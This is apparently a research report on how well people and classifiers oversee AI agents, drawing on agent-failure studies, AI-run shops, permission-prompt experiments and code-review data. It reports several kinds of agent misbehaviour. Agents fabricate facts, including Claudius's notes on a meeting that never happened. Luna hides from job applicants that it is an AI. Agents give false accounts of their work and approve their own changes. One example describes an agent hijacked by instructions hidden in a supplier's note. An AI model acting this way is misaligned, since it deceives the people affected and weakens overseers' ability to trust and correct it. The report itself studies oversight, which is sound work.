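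An agent, tool or automated check flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and agents responded to trouble in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of those responses fully removed the wrong information, and only four removed part of it. A reviewer who finds the wrong hotel date therefore has to correct the agent's notes as well as the booking. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, and restarting would have repeated it.

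The symptom is also a poor guide to the cause. In 44 runs a check had wrongly approved the work, but the underlying errors were of five kinds: 16 bad decisions, 16 fabrications, six garbled handovers between agents, four misreadings and two defective instructions. Each kind would have needed a different check. Catching a fabrication would have meant asking where a fact came from, while catching a garbled handover would have meant comparing the agents' task with the user's request.

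These classifications, too, are Claude's. Human labels give them some support. In 52 of the 88 runs with a human-labelled decisive step, Claude placed the error within one step of it. A more basic limitation on using the findings as warning signs is that the sample contains only failed runs. Agents in successful runs may also repeat steps, voice doubts or change plans. Without comparable figures for those runs, nobody can calculate the false alarm rate of a reviewer who steps in whenever one of these signs appears.

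### Mismanagement over days and weeks

An agent that runs a business makes hundreds of small decisions, and many of its worst mistakes are visible only in their combined effect. Andon Labs first studied this in a simulation called Vending-Bench, published in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, every model tested had some runs that went wrong because the agent misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page explains that the successor simulates a full year and adds complications such as dishonest suppliers. A model's headline score is its average over five runs. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it can hide one disastrous year among four good ones, which matters to a shop owner who gets only one run.

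The first real shop ran for a month in 2025 and lost money. The second phase used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a customer database and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also required Claudius to research both the price and the delivery time before quoting either. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became more realistic, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

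A reviewer who tracked only discounts would have wrongly judged Seymour Cash, the shop's new AI chief executive, a great success. The number of discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but according to Anthropic it also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the revenue entirely. It denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Seymour Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

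Anthropic made several changes at once, and its employees had begun to tire of haggling, so it is hard to say which change helped most. PYMNTS reports that when *Wall Street Journal* reporters took over a version of the shop and tried to manipulate it, the shop gave stock away and ended more than $1,000 in the red.

Andon Market is a larger test, in which Andon Labs gave the agent Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Some of Luna's mistakes became obvious as soon as they affected the shop. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which relays *New York Times* reporting, says that scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. Luna also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff and then put them on sale.

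Luna's failure to enforce its own rules took much longer to surface. It had written an employee handbook that required a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts, which, if the late arrivals were evenly spread, puts the third on about the fourth shift. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna took weeks to act because the handbook had "disappeared" from its memory. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes months of warnings and extra training with no contractual consequence. People at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its rules and reconsider. Luna then recommended dismissal, which they reviewed and carried out.

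In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's early days, Luna wrote that it had immediately reported a broken checkout tool to the "Board". A broken tool produces an error message, but Luna had no such message to report when a policy was forgotten. Someone had to compare the handbook with the attendance record to find the lapse.

That delay doesn't show that the human supervisors were inattentive, because they may have seen the problem early and waited. The founders had said they would be "monitoring every interaction", according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). But co-founder Lukas Petersson said in Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* that they had designed their oversight to let Luna show what it could do, not to steer its decisions as it made them. The delay therefore measures how long Luna left the problem alone,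 not how long a reviewer would take to find it.

The shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200. Petersson blames lenient management and a lack of business sense. The drop alone doesn't prove that, because rent is $7,500 a month, and four months of it would come to $30,000 if Luna's budget covers the lease. New shops run by people lose money too. Luna estimated that it needed sales of about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Comparing daily sales with that estimate would have given a much earlier warning than the balance. Petersson says that Luna understands its finances better than the earlier vending agents, which kept buying when they were close to bankruptcy. But the headline of an SFGate visit in September 2026, carried in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run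 Store* (2026), described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

Employees at the Stockholm café noticed Mona's mistakes before any accounts could show them. They displayed its odd purchases to customers on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame". In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, a barista told the news agency AFP that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. The finances also suggested problems, but in less detail. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) put sales since mid-April at more than $5,700, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left. People affected by an agent's decisions can be a good source of evidence, provided that someone with authority over the agent hears their complaints.

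### Failures that give no sign

Some failures leave nothing unusual in the result, the agent's account of its work or the costs. The agent that used one fly to represent the whole group produced a silent defect, an error that passes the checks provided and makes the work look finished. Three sources of such errors are especially hard to see.

An agent can fail by relying on an assumption it never states. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, labelling a fly's leg as planted or swinging makes sense only while the fly is walking. When the fly is grooming or standing still, the same leg movements mean something else, so the analysis needs a second file that records when the fly walked. An agent that assumed constant walking could still label every frame, and a reviewer would see nothing odd in the list of labels.

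An agent can also fail by not making a search it needed. An engineer at Anthropic asked the agent Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Another agent, Seymour Cash, looked up two wholesalers, proposed $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds and was ready to go ahead. Anthropic recounts that another employee then mentioned the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. The agents' messages described real research and a clear calculation but contained no sign that a legal check was missing, and most reviewers would not have known to look for one.

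Side effects can also occur where the user wouldn't look. A user waiting for a code repository has no reason to check the chat system's directory for a renamed administrator. Other side effects affect outsiders. bzh.life reports that, during job interviews for Andon Market, Luna didn't always tell applicants it was an AI. One applicant found out after remarking that its camera was off. The people who deployed Luna could have read a good summary of that interview without learning that the applicant hadn't known Luna was an AI.

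Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that failures are more likely to be subtle or to cascade as agents gain abilities such as lasting memory and a free choice of tools. Reviewers can partly compensate by writing down in advance which assumptions must hold, which sources the agent must consult, and which systems should be unchanged at the end. This checklist covers only the problems its author thought of, so for a task about onion trading, a trader would write a better one than an engineer.

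### What the agent's written reasoning adds

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and a reviewer who reads it can spot a problem before the agent acts, such as a wrong assumption, a doubt or a plan to do something nobody requested. In 14 of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent voiced uncertainty, for example by asking for verification, and no other agent acted on it, though a person reading along could have.

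But even a careful reviewer who read only the agents' words could not have found the contradiction in the 41 runs where no agent mentioned the contrary evidence it had received.

Passi and Singh warn that agents' explanations grow unwieldy as tasks become more complex, and that even a coherent explanation may not help the reader understand what happened. Claudius, for example, wrote coherent notes about a meeting with the security team that never took place.

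Reviewers also can't assume that reasoning will become more informative as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability, how well someone can tell from a model's reasoning what it is doing, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. A worrying passage in an agent's reasoning is a good reason to stop and look, but its absence is much weaker evidence that the work is sound. For anything costly or irreversible, the reviewer therefore also needs a record that the agent didn't write, such as the airline's booking record or the bank statement.

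## Do people stop a dangerous action when they are asked to approve it?

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 910 of 1,053 paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command when a permission prompt asked them about it. In two smaller studies by other researchers, people refused between roughly a third and three-quarters of the unsafe or unrequested actions, depending on how the approval process worked. Participants in those studies were probably more alert because they had nothing to do but review requests, and many of the requests were bad.

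### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything harmful.

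The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's screening classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, the margin of error on the human rate is about two percentage points either way, so chance can't explain why it is so low. Because the researchers knew which request was dangerous, the testers' 13.6% is the actual share of dangerous commands that they caught.

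Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that fatigue was the cause. Anthropic doesn't report randomly assigning testers to see the dangerous prompt early or late. A tester who approves everything without reading gets through more prompts in an hour than a careful one, so hasty testers may have been overrepresented among those who reached 50 prompts. Anthropic also hasn't published how many testers were in each group, so the uncertainty around the 5% is unknown. A better test would randomly assign each person to see the dangerous command as, say, the 5th prompt or the 60th.

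### What a person would have added to the classifier

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
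| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both would have raised the number of commands blocked from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). The other 110 would still have gone through.

The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16, or 13.6%. Both may have missed some commands because those commands looked harmless. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, many of the 116 could be repeats of one command that the classifier misjudged.

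A second approval therefore adds almost nothing when people approve prompts the way these testers did. The calculation assumes that the person sees every prompt and keeps approving at the same rate. A person might add more if an organisation sent them only the few actions with the most serious consequences. Six extra blocks could also be worthwhile if one of them saved a production database. However, the table contains only dangerous commands, so it leaves out the harm done by refusing good ones.

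### Why people reject plans more often than commands

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had reported a 93% approval rate. The rejection rate therefore fell from 7% to 3%, which could be because users paid less attention, the agent behaved better or the sample of users was different.

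The 3% of prompts that users reject may include few dangerous actions. If 10 of every 1,000 prompts are for dangerous actions and users catch 13.6% of those, as the testers did, they would reject one or two dangerous actions. The other 28 or 29 rejected actions would be safe, though perhaps not what the user wanted.

The 39% is just as hard to interpret, because users also reject safe plans when they prefer a different design. Rejecting a plan is the normal way to get a revised one. Plans also arrive less often than prompts, and before there is any work to discard.

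People may care more about the direction of the work than about individual commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. When asked why they intervened, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% that it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rarer than misunderstandings, so the answers don't show that developers ignore them. But a plan does let users check for the most common problems at once.

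A permission prompt is a poor place to object to an agent's approach, because the agent can't tell from a denied command whether the developer means "not this file" or "stop solving it this way". Based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach.

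This evidence doesn't show that people catch more dangerous steps in plans than in permission prompts, because Anthropic's experiment put the dangerous command only in a permission prompt. To compare the two, researchers would have to hide the same dangerous step in a plan and count how many people noticed it.

### How far the result applies to real work

The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, in a test environment where deleting a database did no real harm. Practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study said that how closely they examined an agent's work depended on the consequences of an action, the importance of the task, time pressure and their trust in the agent, so people may be more careful with their own production systems than the testers were. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The experiment can't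 show which effect was larger.

It is also unclear who the testers were. Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers", but the caption of its chart, as reproduced by Willison, calls them "paid developers". A software tester may not recognise a destructive shell command as quickly as a developer who writes shell commands every day.

The average could also hide differences between people. A rate of 13.6% could mean that everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven, or that one person in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none. The data fit both explanations because each tester saw only one dangerous command. An organisation could select careful reviewers if they exist, but it would have to change the prompts or the workload if everyone is equally inattentive.

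More seriously, Anthropic published no false alarm rates for the testers or for the classifier on the same sessions, although in March it had reported that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by its own staff. Without those rates, a reviewer who refuses anything that looks alarming would appear excellent. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses pairs of tasks with the same request and command, where the command is dangerous in one workspace and harmless in the other. Automated approvers that relied on the text blocked the command in both. A person who sees only the text of a command also has difficulty telling the two cases apart.

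Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, but it acknowledged some limits. In its March post, it wrote that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The 13.6% is therefore a measure of how the hired testers behaved in one setting, and Anthropic's advice is based on the assumption that people can do better when they try.

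Its one comparison from real use agrees with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But a model graded the harm, and Anthropic didn't assign users to one mode or the other, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

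No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* reported the figures without testing them. Willison noted that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He asked for independent confirmation of a different claim in the same article, that no attack in an outside evaluation had hijacked Claude through instructions hidden in material it read.

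### Studies in which people caught more

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of everyday tasks involving email, a trip to the airport and follow-up work. The agent's 18 actions included 11 that the tasks required and seven that went beyond them. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

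These participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers, but the two rates measure different things. Yan counted any action outside the task as overreach, whether or not it was harmful. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some approvals were probably sensible choices rather than lapses of attention, although 12 people also let the agent read private messages it didn't need to see.

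In a second group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the routine actions by itself and passed the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These 44 people saw fewer prompts but blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no more than those who reviewed everything. Reducing the number of prompts from 18 to 10 may be too small a change to matter, since fatigue has little time to build up over 18 decisions. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that reviewers automatically become more careful once software removes routine requests.

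Letting people set rules beforehand didn't help either. A third group of 35 people set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, allowing each kind always, never or only with permission. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the agent was about to act, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Yan added some people to this group after the random assignment had ended, so comparisons with it are less reliable.

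Some dangerous requests look harmless even to an attentive reviewer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask permission to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can see the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

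Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four versions of the approval screen, with 20 people per version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of which were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Acceptable requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
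| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around what the action would cause | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether organising it better also helped. After statistical adjustment, the last two versions differed by 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. With either version, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests in which the problem depended on several connected steps.

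The gains also come with drawbacks that look smaller when given as percentages. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and these rates still held, replacing the short description with the best screen would stop about three more unsafe actions. People would also refuse about 58 more acceptable ones and spend almost five more hours deciding. This might be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for routine file edits.

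These rates might not hold in ordinary work, however. Hossain and colleagues warn that when violations are rare, people who are used to approving everything become the main risk. In their study half of the requests were unsafe, and in Yan's seven in 18 were. Anthropic's testers encountered one planted command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts, which is closer to ordinary work. They also had a coding task to finish, while the other participants only reviewed requests. No experiment has isolated the effect of either difference, but both would lower the catch rate when people use agents for ordinary work.

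Reviewers may also struggle when the agent itself misleads them. *Are You Sure?* (2026) reports another experiment, in which susceptibility to deception through a compromised agent (one that an attacker has turned against its user) was widespread among 303 people. The paper's subject is broader than permission prompts, but a reviewer who relies on such an agent's description of an action is exposed to the same deception.

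### What developers do with their own prompts

Nobody has published a catch rate for developers working on their own projects, but developers' accounts of their habits suggest that the testers' behaviour wasn't limited to the experiment. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

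Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review can't fully make up for this, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

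Developers who knew about the dangers didn't report being more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many prompts they approve. The figures are people's own estimates, the sample doesn't represent all developers, and approvals given without close review weren't necessarily wrong.

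Agents often cause damage without having asked anyone for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without prompting. In 31, a few of which are also among the 80, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. In one such case, the agent requested permission to run a Python setup script, a routine step in installing software, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained.

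## Do reviewers find the errors in an agent's finished work?

Reviewers often miss errors in an agent's finished work when nothing points to them. In one experiment, 36 programmers fixed 28 of 71 planted silent defects, or 39%. In another, people who checked an agent's answers to everyday questions caught about half of the wrong ones. A reviewer has more to examine in finished work than in a permission prompt, but still has to work out what could be wrong.

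### An experiment with planted defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each programmer six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automated checks in two others, where a comment explained why. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were warned in the introductory instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

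The catch rate depended heavily on the defect:

| Task | What the agent's code got wrong | Participants who fixed it | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONFLICTS | Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| ATTENDANCE | Dropped members who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| EQUIPMENT | Kept a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
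| WAITLIST | Kept the first request listed instead of the earliest one made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| TAGS | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| BILLING | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The 39% is an average over these six defects, and a different six could have produced a much higher or lower figure, so it isn't an estimate of how many errors reviewers miss in general.

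People who missed a defect were usually confident that the code met every requirement, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). Their average confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when they had fixed the defect. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) found a similar pattern among 86 Python programmers who judged assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a statement in code about what must be true at a given point. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and reported similar confidence in both kinds of judgement.

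Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.9 points higher on the task where they succeeded, though finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough. The ratings were useful only for comparing a person's own tasks, because participants who generally gave higher ratings didn't check more than others. The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart activity and breathing, but none of these reliably distinguished successful reviews from failed ones.

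### Where the reviews broke down

In the BILLING task, the agent had to calculate what each member owed. An approved charge adds to the total, a refund reduces it, and a cancelled charge leaves it unchanged. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations. With some invented amounts, these are three tests that a participant might have run:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
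|---|---|---|
| One approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

Only the third test exposes the defect. Someone who ran only the first two would have seen correct totals and could reasonably have concluded that the code worked, even though the second test covers one of the requirements. Reading the refund code would also have revealed the problem.

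Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 reviews, across all six tasks:

- In 65 reviews, they did something beyond running the required checks.
- In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task.
- In 35, they produced evidence that could expose the defect.
- In 30, they recognised the defect.
- In 26, they fixed it.

They fixed another two defects without following this path, for example by reading and editing the code directly.

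Most failures occurred when participants chose what to check. In 23 reviews, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Those who examined a risk specific to the task fixed the defect 65% of the time. Five people produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. In the BILLING example, that would mean accepting a balance of $50 after a full refund.

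These counts depend partly on the researchers' judgement of what each action was for. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the messages and tests, and agreed with the first researcher 75% of the time.

Reviews that fixed the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for those that missed it. Anyone who found a defect also had to correct the code and test it again, so the difference doesn't prove that people find more defects by checking more slowly.

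More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Delegating to agents every day may improve how people write instructions without improving their ability to judge the resulting code.

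### Feedback and visible failures

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in that first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. The share of reviews that went beyond the required checks was about 91% in both rounds, but participants recognised 54% of defects in the second round, compared with 31% in the first. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for which tasks people had received.

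The feedback probably contributed to this improvement. One participant said failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect a trap, so they checked the later tasks more carefully. But everyone received feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice. People at work rarely learn within minutes which errors they missed, so the first round may be closer to ordinary conditions. However, another participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth much effort.

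A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and two more fixes would have raised it to 27%. Participants also fixed about 40% of silent defects both before and after the visible failure. The researchers therefore treat the short-lived benefit as suggestive.

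If the pattern holds, it is a problem for anyone who supervises a fairly reliable agent, because most errors will follow a series of successes.

### Web errands and research questions

People have similar trouble with work that isn't code. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies led by Microsoft Research staff, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three errands at once in Magentic-UI, using its standard trace of steps, summaries and screenshots. Among the errands that participants completed, the researchers found errors in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 lists of tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

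In the aquarium task, the agent often couldn't find the child's ticket price, and in six attempts it estimated the price instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In the one failed pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the cart when the cart contained only two, and the participant read the trace and believed it.

These results include every error that remained, even those that a participant noticed but couldn't correct or decided didn't matter, so they don't measure how often participants caught errors. One participant received five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was "probably good enough". Running three errands at once may also have made people less careful, although most of them wanted to use such an agent that way.

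### Do better displays help?

Participants found the standard trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tested three shorter displays in a second study. The Flowchart showed the agent's main steps as connected boxes. The Citation display gave a short justification of the answer, with phrases that linked to the supporting screenshots. The Specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example, that someone buying a museum membership wouldn't bring guests.

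Participants judged answers that the agent had already given:

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Mean time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The large percentage gap between the Flowchart and the Specification appears to come from only six judgements, since the percentages correspond to 9 and 15 out of 23 wrong answers. Each display also had its own three questions, so the Specification may have had easier ones.

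Participants' explanations suggest that the type of display could still matter. Six of them accepted a wrong answer at least once because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to see that the agent visited a sensible website, but not that it misread the page or stopped scrolling too soon.

For the third study, the researchers combined the Specification with the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with this interface and half with a version of the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

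The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, an effect size that divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual results. Values around 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 count as small, medium and large.

Accuracy barely changed with the new interface, rising from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18). When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271 (g = -0.65). When they mistakenly accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7 (g = 0.85). These estimates are very uncertain. The plausible range for the time saved includes zero, and the range for the increase in confidence starts just above zero.

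The interface that slightly improved accuracy did not help participants catch more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either interface. The gain came entirely from right answers, of which they rejected 2 of 24 with the standard trace and none with the other interface.

With the new interface, participants were more confident when they missed an error (4.8) than when they found one (4.2). The researchers suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed to this. They had written the checklist by hand from the agent's trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. A display like this makes the agent's account easier to read but can also make a false claim more convincing.

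Other displays have improved accuracy on a different kind of task, answering questions about what an agent did. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, a visual display of a coding agent's steps. In its study, 20 people answered 95% of questions about an agent's steps and errors correctly with VibeTrace, compared with 76% with a coding tool's ordinary display. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 80% to 93% with its display when eight people looked up information such as how an agent had spent its time or what files it had produced.

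Both studies asked participants specific questions about a trace, whereas a reviewer of finished work has to decide whether there is an error at all. The evidence may also be missing from the trace. If the agent had never found the aquarium's child price, for example, no display could have shown it to participants. These tools may be most useful when a reviewer already suspects a problem and needs to locate it.

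Explanations don't necessarily help people judge the work either. Kaufman and Murali found that explanations in ordinary language didn't help programmers judge assertions overall. Of the aids in these experiments, the feedback between rounds in Dissanayake and colleagues' study was followed by the clearest improvement in judging finished work, but the study can't show how much of that improvement the feedback caused.

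### Does anyone review agents' code in real projects?

Nobody knows where all the errors are in a real project, so researchers can't calculate what share of them reviewers catch. But they can use the project's records to see who reviewed an agent's work and what someone had to repair later. Most of this evidence comes from public projects on GitHub, a site where people share and develop code. An agent or a person proposes a change in a pull request, and someone with the authority to accept it merges it into the project.

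Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents and found no recorded review for 61%. Another 23% had reviews only from AI agents, which leaves about 16% in which a person took part in the review.

In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, however, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human ones, so the researchers' data don't show that people neglect agents' work in particular. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix something, compared with 2% of their comments on human work. The remaining comments weren't necessarily careful assessments, because the researchers' main category for human review also included short messages such as "done" and "thanks".

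The developer who started the agent may have checked its code without leaving a comment, so code with no recorded review may still have been read. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person together with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. That figure doesn't show how closely the person had checked the work.

Human review of agents' code may also have become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, similar to the share for human work. But in 40% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agents' code receives more independent review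 than human code; otherwise, it receives less.

A recorded approval may not come from a person. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where agents built 57 merged changes and also submitted the approvals for them. The company's records showed one person checking another's work, so anyone who used them to measure human review would have overestimated it.

### How closely do people review agents' code?

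The evidence on how thoroughly reviewers check agents' work is mixed. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviewing period to 36.8% in the second. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth.

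The median time from a pull request's opening to its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best fits this combination of more approvals, fewer comments and longer waits. Approval of human-written code in the same projects didn't rise, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the researchers didn't directly measure the quality of the agents' code. If it improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. A later test, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found rising approval but not the expected shift towards lower-effort language in reviewers' comments.

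*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. They may have reviewed it more closely, or the code may have needed more correction.

### What gets through

Agents' merged changes need repair more often than people's. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed pull requests merged in popular projects, mostly during the first half of 2025. Within 30 days, 4.5% of the agents' changes had a verified fix, meaning a later change that corrected a problem the first one had introduced. Agents' changes were about 1.6 times as likely to need such a fix as people's changes in the same projects over the same period.

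The 4.5% probably understates the number of defects, because a defect that nobody noticed within 30 days would count as a success. The comparison also can't show how well reviewers performed, because it doesn't include the defects they had already stopped. It covers agents from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer or different mistakes. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined merged bug fixes by agents and reached a compatible conclusion, that faster merging and higher acceptance didn't consistently go with better code afterwards.

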